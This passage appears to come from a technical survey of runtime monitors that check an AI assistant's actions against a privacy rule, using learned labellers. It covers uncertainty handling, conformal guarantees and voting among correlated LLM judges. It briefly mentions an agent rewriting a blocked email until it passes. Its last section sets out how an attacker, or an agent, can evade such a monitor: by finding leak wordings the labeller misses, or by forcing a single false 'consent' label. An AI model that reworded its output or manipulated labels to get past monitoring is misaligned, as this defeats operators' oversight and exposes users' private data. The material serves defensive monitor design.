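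Stoller and colleagues hid 47% of the events in the test records. They grouped the records by the estimated probability that the rule held, then compared each group's average estimate with the share of its records in which the rule held. The average difference was 0.02, compared with 0.31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the program looked up which command each missing event belonged to.

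The same sum could handle wrong labels if the designer weights each possible event by how likely the labeller would be to output the observed label for that event. The sum also lets later evidence change an earlier estimate. With a model of the system, a later message that would be unlikely after a leak lowers the probability that the leak happened. In NeSyA, the probability of "violated" can never fall, because no transition leaves that state.

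This method is hard to apply to an AI assistant because it needs a model of the system. The rover's model had six hidden states, and its designers learned the probabilities from 100 complete records. An assistant that writes free text for thousands of users has no comparably small set of states, and a poor model gives inaccurate probabilities.

A less ambitious use is to decide when to request a label. A project page by Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, also titled *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, describes a follow-up that estimates how likely each monitor is to detect a violation soon, and gives more of the monitoring budget to monitors where that risk is high. For an agent, that could mean calling an expensive labeller only when a private record has just entered the conversation.

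A monitor that computes a probability still needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) builds an ordinary finite automaton that raises the alarm exactly when the probability of an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. It proves that checking whether an automaton does this correctly is coNP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely. The guarantee also takes the hidden Markov model as given.

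### An explicit "unknown"

In the second design, the labeller outputs "true", "false" or "unknown" instead of a probability, and the monitor checks whether the unknowns affect its verdict. *RobTL* (2022), a logic for physical systems under disturbance, treats a comparison with a threshold as unknown if the threshold lies inside the estimate's confidence interval. A designer could similarly treat every classifier score between 0.2 and 0.8 as unknown.

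To combine the answers, monitors commonly use Kleene's strong logic, which *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) sets out with the order false < unknown < true. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown alone. "Once" is then the highest value so far. If "fine, go on" is unknown for consent and the email is definitely a leak, the rule at step 6 has the value

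¬true ∨ unknown = unknown.

Other three-valued logics would give worse monitors. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) explains that in weak Kleene logic, a formula is undefined if any part of it is. An uncertain "leak" label on the calendar entry at step 3 would therefore make the verdict on the whole rule unknown, although step 3 sends nothing. Łukasiewicz's logic differs from Kleene's on implication. According to *Towards Proved Formal Specification and Verification of STL Operators as Synchronous Observers* (2023), it makes "unknown implies unknown" true. If the labeller could judge neither the leak nor the consent, a monitor using that logic would judge the email compliant.

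"Unknown" differs from the verdict "undecided". After step 4 the rule is undecided because the assistant has not yet written to anyone, and waiting may settle it. After step 6 it is unknown because nobody is sure what happened at step 5, and someone has to check. Bollig defines verdicts by what an observer knows, and gives "?" in both situations. An operator would want two symbols, since only an unknown is worth sending to a reviewer. The reviewer's answer can come late. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) gives metric temporal logic a three-valued semantics that treats what the monitor has received so far as partial knowledge, which later information can complete.

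#### Keeping the unknown as a symbol

Kleene's tables do not record where an unknown came from. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, give each unknown its own symbol and reason about it with a constraint solver. Their first example is a monitor that adds up a processor's last three load readings and requires the sum to be at most 15. The first reading is missing but lies between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. The monitor updates its sum by adding the newest reading and subtracting the one that drops out. If it stores only ranges, the sum after the third reading is 10 to 14. Adding 7 and subtracting "1 to 5" then gives 12 to 20, so the monitor can't tell whether the sum exceeds 15. If it stores the missing reading as a symbol x, the new sum is x + 9 + 7 − x = 16, which definitely violates the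 limit.

In the Northgate example, let x stand for "step 5 was consent". If the assistant sends leaking emails at steps 6 and 9, Kleene's logic gives two separate unknowns. The symbolic monitor records that each email is a violation exactly when x is false, so one answer from a reviewer settles both.

The solver can also use assumptions about the system. Suppose the assistant's software lets users agree to a disclosure only through a form that lists the data. The operator can then add the assumption that consent occurs only at a step right after the form appears. The assistant's offer at step 4 was an ordinary message, so x must be false and the verdict becomes "violated", without another judgement by a model. Assumptions can also remove the need to observe an event. In an example from *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties*, a rule forbids event b for 20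 units of time, and the system guarantees that b never occurs within ten units after event a. If the monitor observes a at times 0 and 10, it can report "satisfied" even if it cannot observe b.

Kallwies and colleagues call a monitor sound if it gives only correct verdicts, and perfect if it also draws every conclusion that the inputs and assumptions allow. For true-or-false data, they prove that a perfect monitor needs only a fixed amount of memory, however many unknowns arrive. In *General Anticipatory Monitoring for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez show that many temporal logics on finite traces translate into this true-or-false setting, with formulas that grow only in proportion to the originals. The monitor saves memory by merging the symbols that stand for unknown values. If each of ten replies may or may not be consent, the rule needs only one symbol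 for "at least one of them was consent". But after such a merge, the monitor can't use a reviewer's answer about one particular reply, so a designer who wants late corrections has to keep the separate symbols and use more memory.

In a test on data from car emission checks, the monitor reached the right verdict when 20% of the readings could be off by up to 7%. When readings were completely unknown and the monitor had no assumptions to use, it reached no definite verdict.

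A learned proposition is closer to the second case, because a wrong "leak" label is the opposite of the truth, whereas a wrong speed reading is usually near the true speed. "Once" also makes an unknown last as long as a false consent label does. After one unknown reply, the verdict on every later leak is unknown until the user clearly consents or a reviewer decides that the reply was not consent. The operator must then either treat unknowns as violations, which causes false alarms, or let them pass, which causes misses. Soundness also depends on the definite labels being right. If the model labels "fine, go on" as consent with high confidence, the monitor receives "true" rather than "unknown", even if the label is wrong.

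### Opinions with belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A score of 0.5 may mean that the evidence is evenly split or that there is hardly any. Subjective logic separates the two. An opinion about a proposition is a tuple (b, d, u, a), in which b is belief, d is disbelief, u is uncertainty and b + d + u = 1. The base rate a is the probability one would assume without any evidence. With r observations for the proposition and s against it,

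b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W),

where W is usually 2. The expected probability is b + a·u.

If two readings of an email find a leak and one does not, the opinion has belief b = 0.4, disbelief d = 0.2 and uncertainty u = 0.4. With 20 readings for and 10 against, b = 0.63, d = 0.31 and u = 0.06. With a base rate of 1%, the expected probability of a leak rises from 0.40 to 0.63, because the prior counts for less as evidence accumulates. But the formula treats each reading as new evidence. Zhang and Martinez found that ten readings by one model provided less evidence than two independent readings, so repeated readings would lower the uncertainty much too fast.

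*Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle) uses such opinions as the propositions of a temporal logic. "Not" swaps belief and disbelief, "and" uses subjective logic's version of multiplication, and "or" uses the dual of that operation. "Next" takes the opinion from the following step. "Eventually" (F) and "always" (G) merge the opinions from successive steps with a fusion operator that the designer chooses. For Fφ, the monitor stops and returns "satisfied" once the merged opinion passes a test such as b ≥ 0.8 with low uncertainty. For Gφ, it stops and returns "refuted" once the merged opinion fails a similar test. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

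The choice of fusion operator can change the verdict on the same trace. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car's belief that its situation is safe starts high, drops briefly after a perception error and then recovers. The rule is "always safe", and the monitor refutes it if the merged belief falls below 0.8. With cumulative fusion, which adds up evidence from all steps, the merged belief stays above 0.8 and the rule holds. With "consensus and compromise" fusion, which reacts more strongly to conflict, the merged belief falls below 0.8 and the monitor refutes the rule.

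Herd and colleagues present this as a feature, since the designer can choose how much tolerance a rule should have. It makes sense for a hypothesis that stays true or false over time, such as "the camera works" or "this client already knows about the illness", but less sense for events. Suppose an assistant sends 49 harmless emails and one that leaks, and each email counts as one observation for or against "no leak". Cumulative fusion gives b = 49/52 = 0.94 and d = 0.02, so the merged opinion strongly supports "no leak ever" even though one email leaked. In ordinary LTL, that one leak would make the rule false. The paper mentions another reading, in which each step is a separate uncertain event, but doesn't develop it.

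The language also cannot express the example rule, because it has neither "until" nor "once". The published tests use only artificial traces of 80 steps, so the logic's performance on a real classifier's output is still unknown.

### Label sets with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction starts from the labeller's past mistakes. Instead of one label, it returns a set C(x) of labels, with the guarantee, as *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) writes it for a two-label task,

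P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where Y is the true label and α is the error rate that the designer accepts. The set {true} or {false} acts as a definite label, and {true, false} as "unknown", so the monitors above can read the result directly.

To build the sets, the designer takes k examples with known labels and computes a misfit for each, which measures how badly the score fits the true label. If p̂ is the score for "leak", the misfit can be 1 − p̂ for a real leak and p̂ for a harmless message. The cut-off is the pth smallest misfit, where p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and C(x) contains every label whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off. With 99 examples and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest misfit. If the cut-off is 0.75, an email scored at 0.62 gets both labels and one scored at 0.9 gets only "true". If it is below 0.5, some sets are empty, and a monitor should treat those as unknown too.

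To cover all the labels in a run, the designer can again use the sum of the individual error rates as an upper limit, known as the union bound. If each of 50 steps has a set that contains the truth with probability 99.9%, all 50 do with probability at least

1 − 50 × 0.001 = 95%.

The bound is only slightly below the 95.1% that independent errors would give. If every set in a run contains the truth, every definite verdict from a sound monitor is correct. At most 5% of runs can therefore end in a wrong definite verdict. The guarantee doesn't limit how many runs end in "unknown".

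The drawback is the amount of calibration data required. If p is larger than k, the cut-off is infinite and every set contains both labels. To avoid this at 99.9%, the designer needs at least 999 labelled examples. If the rule needs two learned labels at every step, the run has 100 labels, each needs 99.95%, and the minimum rises to 1,999.

Alternatively, the designer can calibrate on whole runs, setting the cut-off from the worst misfit in each run. For 95%, this requires only 19 fully labelled runs. With so few, the cut-off is the worst misfit in any of them, so one badly misjudged email can turn most later labels into "unknown". *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports results for calibration at a random time and over whole episodes.

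Rare events are a more serious problem because the guarantee is an average over all messages. If one message in 1,000 is a leak, a labeller that always returns {false} meets a 99.9% target. The designer can calibrate separately on real leaks, but a 99.9% guarantee then requires at least 999 of them, and few operators will have that many.

#### When the next run is different

All of this assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this, but fifty emails from one conversation generally don't, because they resemble each other more than they resemble emails from the next conversation. The 999 examples should therefore come from 999 different runs.

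The assumption can fail without anyone intending it, as when an operator updates the underlying model, connects a new tool or starts serving a hospital instead of a sales team. It can also fail when the agent rewrites a blocked email until it passes, because the messages that go out then depend on the monitor's cut-off. An attacker can break the assumption on purpose by searching for a leak that scores low. The calibration examples don't measure how often such a search succeeds, so the 95% does not apply to it. Work such as *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) aims for guarantees that still hold when the data changes. Such methods generally require a limit on how much the data changes, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it.

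#### Guarantees about the future

Much of the work that combines conformal prediction with temporal logic offers a different guarantee. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) predict what a physical system will do next. They write rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which applies temporal operators to quantities such as altitude and gives each trajectory a margin that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule. On calibration trajectories, they measure how far the predicted margin exceeds the true one and set a cut-off C as described above. If the predicted margin on a new trajectory is greater than C, the rule will hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the designer accepts.

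The test used a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. With 5,680 calibration flights and δ = 5%, the prediction was too optimistic by more than C in four of 100 test flights.

A second version of the method puts a region around the predicted state at each future step and, like the union bound, divides δ by the number of steps. For the F-16, this means 0.025% per step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. The simulated-car experiment had only 200 calibration runs, so it used only the first version. The second version also requires formulas without negation, because negation turns a lower bound on a quantity into an upper bound, just as it reverses the effect of a labelling error.

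Other guarantees concern different sources of error. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds conformal sets of candidate formulas when it translates an instruction into LTL, so its guarantee is about whether the formula matches the instruction. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) attaches a confidence level to each verdict, but the uncertainty is about how the run will continue.

Lindemann and colleagues treat the states observed so far as exact, which is reasonable for an altitude from a simulator. After step 5, their method could estimate whether the assistant is about to send an email that leaks information, but it would treat the classifier's label for "fine, go on" as a fact.

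## When labellers disagree

An operator who doubts the label on "fine, go on" can reword the question for the same model, ask a different model, or ask a person. If the answers differ, the remedy depends on why. A model that changes its answer when only the wording changes is unstable. If two models give different answers to a question that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Two people who know all the facts and still disagree may have different ideas of what consent is, in which case no model can satisfy both.

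### One model, two answers

Some models read a list of policies and judge whether a message breaks any of them. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested four such models, changing only the order of the list. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained for this task, was right on 81.65% of samples with the original order and 74.23% with other orders. Verdicts can also change while accuracy stays about the same. Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on scored about 77% either way, but its verdicts on the same sample matched across orders only 89% of the time.

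In another test, Li and colleagues deleted the one rule that a message broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. It seems to rely partly on a general notion of harm, which is a problem for an operator whose definition of "leak" differs from the model's.

A labeller that judges one proposition per prompt has no list to reorder, but its definition still has clauses and exceptions in some order. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote a safety policy for judging agents' records. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite kept the meaning. Because a model can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, the measure subtracts that baseline:

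excess changes = P(verdict changes after a rewrite) − P(verdict changes on repetition).

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts after a rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% on exact repetition, so the wording had little effect. For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond the repetition baseline. The larger GPT-5.6-sol changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than on exact repetition, where 6.3% differed.

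Weng and colleagues' figures suggest that judges react more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although the researchers conclude that the reactions are about equally strong. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32–71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe", while no cosmetic rewrite changed more than about 10% beyond the baseline. But even a few percent matters for "consent", where one wrong label can make every later leak count as permitted.

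Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, made the same subtraction for 25 judges and noted that it can mislead. If a judge often gives different answers to identical prompts, rewording can't lower its agreement much further, so rewording looks harmless. They therefore don't interpret results where a judge agrees with itself on identical prompts less than 90% of the time. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. That task remained the least stable when they reduced the ratings to two classes, so the number of options doesn't fully explain its instability. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found inconsistencies in all six of its safety judges when it translated or paraphrased the text they were judging.

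A designer can ask the classifier each question in two equivalent wordings and treat the label as unknown if the answers differ. This doubles the number of classifier calls and catches only errors that change with the wording. It misses the error if the classifier wrongly labels "fine, go on" as consent under both wordings.

### Where to take the vote

Different models disagree more often. In Weng and colleagues' tests, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on between 63% and 88% of items. An operator who runs three labellers therefore needs a way to combine them, and the obvious choice is a majority vote. Suppose they label the Northgate conversation like this:

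| | Does the email leak? | Did the user consent? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Labeller 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Labeller 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

If the operator takes a majority vote on each proposition, the monitor receives "leak" and "no consent" and reports a violation. If each labeller feeds its own monitor and the operator takes a majority vote on the verdicts, the same labels produce a two-to-one vote against a violation.

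A vote on verdicts can also find a violation that a vote on propositions misses. Suppose the assistant sends three emails without consent and each of three labellers flags a different one as a leak. The monitor reports a violation when run on any one labeller's labels, so the vote on verdicts is unanimous. But each email gets one vote for "leak" and two against, so a vote on propositions labels none of them a leak, and the monitor reports no violation.

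Legal scholars found this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) repeats their example of a defendant who is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts only the first condition, one accepts only the second, and one accepts both. A majority accepts each condition, but only one judge finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit also describe three workers who should give up a pay rise for a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though each condition is accepted by a majority. The votes on the three emails have the same pattern, with "this email is harmless" as the condition for each email.

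List and Pettit prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group must judge at least two propositions, their conjunction and its negation. No method of combining the members' judgements can meet all of these requirements:

- it accepts any combination of judgements, as long as each member's own judgements are complete and logically consistent;
- it gives every member the same weight;
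- it treats every proposition alike, so that the same pattern of votes always produces the same group judgement;
- its results are always complete and consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

The theorem also applies to temporal logic. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* explains that the same problem arises in any logic that conservatively extends classical logic, as LTL does. According to *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), majority voting gives consistent results in some non-classical logics, but a designer using one would have to give up ordinary "and" and "or".

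In practice, a monitor gives up treating every proposition alike. It takes votes on the propositions and computes the verdict, or it takes votes on the verdicts and ignores the propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls these the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. The theorem doesn't favour either. The better choice for a monitor depends on the labellers' errors, as the table shows for three labellers that err independently of each other and from step to step:

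| Wrong outcome | One labeller | Vote on verdicts | Vote on propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm in 50 harmless messages (1% false leaks) | 39.5% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| False consent in ten user messages (2% false consents) | 18.3% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| All of three subtle leaks missed (each labeller misses two in three) | 29.6% | 21.1% | 40.6% |

In the first two rows, a vote on propositions works much better because it fails only if two labellers make the same mistake on the same message. A vote on verdicts also fails if two labellers make mistakes on different messages, which becomes likely over a long run. The order reverses in the last row because each labeller is usually wrong about a subtle leak, and a majority of such labellers is wrong even more often. Condorcet's jury theorem, which the encyclopedia summarises, guarantees better results from larger groups only if each voter is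 right more often than chance and the voters are independent.

For long runs, a vote on propositions is the better default if the labellers usually recognise the leaks that matter. It also produces a single set of labels that a reviewer can check. With a vote on verdicts, the majority may agree that a violation occurred but not on which email caused it.

The designer can also choose a different voting rule for each proposition. For example, the monitor could count a leak if any labeller reports one, and count consent only if all three labellers report it. It would then report a violation in both examples above. This rule misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms.

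### What voting gains and shared errors remove

If each of three labellers is wrong with probability e and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³.

The first term covers the cases where exactly two are wrong, and the second covers those where all three are. With e = 10%, the sum is 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%, so voting removes almost three quarters of the errors.

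Language models tend to be wrong about the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and whose errors have correlation ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two labellers each have an error rate of 10%, both are wrong on 1% of items when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and on 4.5% when ρ = 0.39. For three labellers, the correlation between pairs doesn't fully determine how often the majority is wrong. With ρ = 0.39 for each pair, the majority is wrong on 8.1% of items under Zhang and Martinez's beta-distribution model, but other patterns of error with the same correlation give figures from 4.5% to 13.6%. The highest figure, which is worse than a single labeller's 10%, occurs when the labellers often err in pairs but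 never all three at once.

The value 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a test of nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. By the formula given earlier for repeated judgements, nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth

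9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An operator can take advantage of this only with labelled examples that show which model is best.

Even when all nine models agreed on an item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Some items were ambiguous, but that does not explain the whole effect. On items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

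*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Two wrong labels for a yes-or-no proposition are always the same, so the relevant measure is how often models err on the same items. Kohli and Gorbett and colleagues measure this directly.

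Choosing labellers from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open-weight models, using a simple classifier called a probe to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one kind of probe, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% against 9.8%, and with another kind of probe it was higher, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families.

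Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. An operator could ask whether an email reveals private information and, separately, whether it reveals none. The method gives only a lower limit on shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim but at least one rejects the true one. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true one in 6 of those, the check finds only the 6.

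None of these experiments measured "leak" or "consent" in agents' traces, so the correlations there could be higher or lower. The 2.8% is still a poor basis for planning. An operator can label a few hundred steps by hand and count how often two labellers are wrong about the same step.

### Keeping the disagreement in the logic

A vote discards the minority's labels, but a logic with more than two values can keep some of that information. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, use four verdicts, in this order:

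satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated.

The verdicts come from an earlier logic, RV-LTL, where "presumably" means that later events could change the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues use the word for a verdict based on a heuristic, such as a test of what a text means. Separate monitors check where data and actions go, the order and timing of events, and the content of the text. The framework takes the highest of their verdicts in the order above, a step called fusion. If the first two monitors return "satisfied" for the Northgate email and the text monitor returns "presumably violated", the fused verdict is "presumably violated". The operator decides in advance whether to block such actions or refer them to a person. Each verdict comes with a list of the monitors that determined it, so the person can see that this one depends on a judgement about text.

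Some rules apply only in certain circumstances. In one of the simulations, an aircraft with a medical marking may not carry other cargo once it crosses the front line. The framework treats crossing the line as a guard that switches the rule on, because crossing is not itself a violation. Adding a guard to a rule can remove refusals but cannot create new ones.

No simulated attack succeeded and the framework refused no harmless actions when it was set to block presumptive violations as well. However, the text monitor only matched a fixed list of cues, so the result is weak evidence about a learned labeller. The four values measure the kind of evidence, not how much the labellers disagree. If three labellers judged the same email, the fused verdict would be the same whether all three said "presumably violated" or one did and the other two said "satisfied". Fusion therefore amounts to counting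 a leak whenever any labeller reports one.

Requirements engineers faced a closer version of this problem when customers gave conflicting descriptions of the same system. Easterbrook and Chechik, in *A Framework for Multi-Valued Reasoning over Inconsistent Viewpoints* (2001), merge such descriptions into one state machine whose truth values can record who agrees with what. A multi-valued model checker then computes the value of a temporal formula on the merged machine, which shows whether a disagreement affects a property the engineers care about.

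A monitor can do the same for a single trace by keeping the labels in a list, one position per labeller. In the first voting example, "leak" has the value (yes, yes, no) and "consent" has (no, yes, no). "Not", "and", "or" and the temporal operators work on each position separately, so for the email the rule has the value

¬leak ∨ consent = (no, no, yes) ∨ (no, yes, no) = (no, yes, yes).

Only labeller 1's labels break the rule. The result is the same as running three monitors side by side, and it shows which disagreements affect the verdict. If all three labellers agree that the user consented, the rule holds in every position however they label the email, so nobody needs to review the case. The operator can limit human review to cases where the final list is mixed.

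The list matters because counts alone lose information. If "leak" has the value 2/3 and "consent" 1/3, and "or" takes the higher value as in Kleene's logic, the rule gets max(1 − 2/3, 1/3) = 1/3. This suggests that one labeller in three favoured "no violation", when two did. Rounding such a value at one half always gives the same verdict as a vote on propositions, so a designer who calculates with counts unknowingly chooses to vote on propositions rather than on the labellers' verdicts.

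These logics cannot detect an error that all the labellers share. If all three mistake "fine, go on" for consent, the list is (yes, yes, yes) and the case never reaches a reviewer.

### When people disagree about the meaning

ASSEBench, a benchmark that Weng and colleagues used, gives each agent record two human labels, one under a strict reading of safety and one under a lenient reading. The labels differ on about a tenth of the records. It makes little sense to call either label an error, because the right label depends on how much risk the operator accepts.

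Disagreement between models is a poor guide to such cases. In Kohli's study, disagreement among the models had a correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among the 100 people. Weng and colleagues found that 18–43% of the verdicts that changed after meaning-preserving rewrites were on clear cases. An operator has to ask people to find out whether a definition is ambiguous.

One way to find the cause of a disagreement is to give two people the same trace and definition, and have each write down a label and the words that led to it. If one of them overlooked a line, the definition is fine and the label needs correcting. If they make different guesses about what the manager told Northgate over the phone, the trace lacks a fact and the label should be "unknown". If they rely on the same words and facts but still reach opposite labels, the definition does not settle the case. It needs rewriting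 if such cases recur or if the label could change a verdict.

Labellers can disagree about the two learned propositions in the example for different reasons. Someone who accepts "fine, go on" as consent has misapplied the operator's definition, and a reminder of it should be enough to correct the mistake. The definition of "leak" doesn't specify whether a hint counts, so two reviewers can both follow it and still disagree about the email to Northgate. The operator could settle this by adding that a message leaks if the recipient could infer from it that the user is ill.

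A majority vote among reviewers would hide the gap. If five of nine count hints as leaks, the reference label becomes "leak" and the other four appear to be wrong, but a different nine might split the other way. Someone with the authority to set the policy has to decide whether hints count. If users themselves want different things, the operator can define a strict and a lenient version of "leak" and let each user choose. The large changes that Weng and colleagues saw between strict and lenient policies suggest that models will respond to such a decision once it is in the prompt. Labels assigned under the old definition then need to be rechecked, along with any thresholds the designer chose using those labels.

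## When an attacker chooses the errors

Error rates and correlations describe how a labeller performs on the messages it usually reads. An attacker trying to get private data past the monitor may be able to influence what those messages say. The attack can succeed if the labeller is wrong just once or twice, in the right place, however accurate it is elsewhere.

Accuracy on a test set is an average over its messages, but an attacker can look for a message that serves their purpose and that the labeller gets wrong. Suppose there are 20 ways to word a leak and the labeller independently misses each with probability 10%. The probability that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. The attacker still has to find that wording, and failed attempts may raise alarms. But a test on ordinary email doesn't measure how many such wordings exist or how hard they are to find.

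*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) compared random and deliberate label errors in small simulated tasks, using agents that tracked their progress with a reward machine. In the Keys World task, one agent failed in 0.8% of runs when 1% of the labels were removed at random, and in 59.1% when half were. When an attacker chose which labels to remove, the same agent failed in 66.4% of runs after losing fewer than three labels in 1,000. It was the only agent of its kind that had learned the task well enough to test. Ten agents trained with extra intermediate rewards failed in only 1.5% to 4.3% of runs when the attacker briefly removed chosen labels.

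The other two tasks show why the effect varies so much. In one, deliberately removing labels for a short time caused no failures, because the agent could repeat the action and receive the label then. In the other, randomly removing half the labels caused no failures, but adding random false labels at the same rate made 7% of runs fail, always because the agent pursued the wrong goal. Nodari explains that a false label at the right moment moves the automaton to the wrong state, and later labels don't bring it back. A false "consent" does the same to the monitor in the Northgate example.

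### The cheapest evasion

To hide a violation in a trace, an attacker must change enough of the learned labels that the monitor no longer reports "violated". The minimum number of changes depends only on the rule and the trace, so an operator can compute it without knowing how the attacker would cause the errors.

Computer scientists have long studied a more general version of this problem. In *Linear-Space Computation of the Edit-Distance between a String and a Finite Automaton*, Allauzen and Mohri (2009) compute the set of insertions, deletions and substitutions with the lowest total weight that makes an automaton accept a string. This calculation is used on protein sequences and speech. Changing labels corresponds to substitution alone. *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (2025) uses a similar measure as one way to score repairs to a trace, but it counts changed steps, so two wrong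 labels at one step would count the same as one.

The calculation goes through the trace one step at a time and keeps one number for each automaton state. Let aᵢ be the correct labels at step i, and let δ(q′, b) be the state that the automaton reaches from q′ when it reads the labels b. Let c(a, b) be the number of learned propositions on which a and b differ, or infinity if they differ on a structural one. Dᵢ(q) is then the smallest number of changes that puts the automaton in state q after step i. It starts at 0 for the initial state and infinity for the others, and the update is

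Dᵢ(q) = min { Dᵢ₋₁(q′) + c(aᵢ, b) }, over all q′ and b with δ(q′, b) = q.

After the last step n, the least effort needed to evade the monitor is the smallest Dₙ(q) among all states except "violated". The example has three states and two learned propositions, so each step takes 3 × 2² = 12 additions. The program needs only the previous step's numbers, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the trace.

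Take the longer version of the Northgate trace, in which the assistant sends leaking emails at steps 6, 9 and 14 and nobody ever consents:

| After step | undecided | satisfied | violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | impossible |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The attacker can keep the automaton in "undecided" by hiding every leak, which takes one label change per leak. Alternatively, a single false consent label at or before step 6 moves the automaton to "satisfied", however many leaks follow. The attacker therefore needs to change only one label. A program that repaired the trace one violation at a time would change three "leak" labels and overestimate the number of changes the attacker needs.

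An operator usually has only the labels that the monitor received, some of which may already be wrong. For a run that raised no alarm, the same calculation can start from those labels, and Dₙ(violated) is then the smallest number of them that would have to be wrong for the run to contain a violation. If the labeller reported a consent at step 5 and a leak at step 6, Dₙ(violated) is 1, because the run contains a violation if that consent label is wrong. If it reported the consent but no leak, the value is 2. If the assistant sent nothing outside the company, the value is infinite, because no mistake about "leak" or "consent" could have hidden a violation. Reviewers can skip the runs with an infinite value and start with those where it is 1.

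*Edit Distance for Pushdown Automata* (2015) describes distance as a way to grade systems that break a specification, where a smaller distance is better because the system is closer to compliance. For a monitor under attack, a violation closer to compliance is more worrying because fewer errors can hide it.

### Which propositions to protect first

To rank the propositions, the operator can repeat the calculation while allowing errors in only one proposition at a time:

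| Proposition | Errors needed to hide k leaking emails | Errors needed to cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| consent | 1 | m, if the user consented m times before a leaking email |
| leak | k | 1, on a harmless outside message sent before any consent |

Whoever runs the monitor should protect "consent" first if they mainly fear missed violations, and "leak" first if they fear that someone will flood the reviewers with false alarms. The priorities differ because a single match is enough to satisfy the temporal operator "once".

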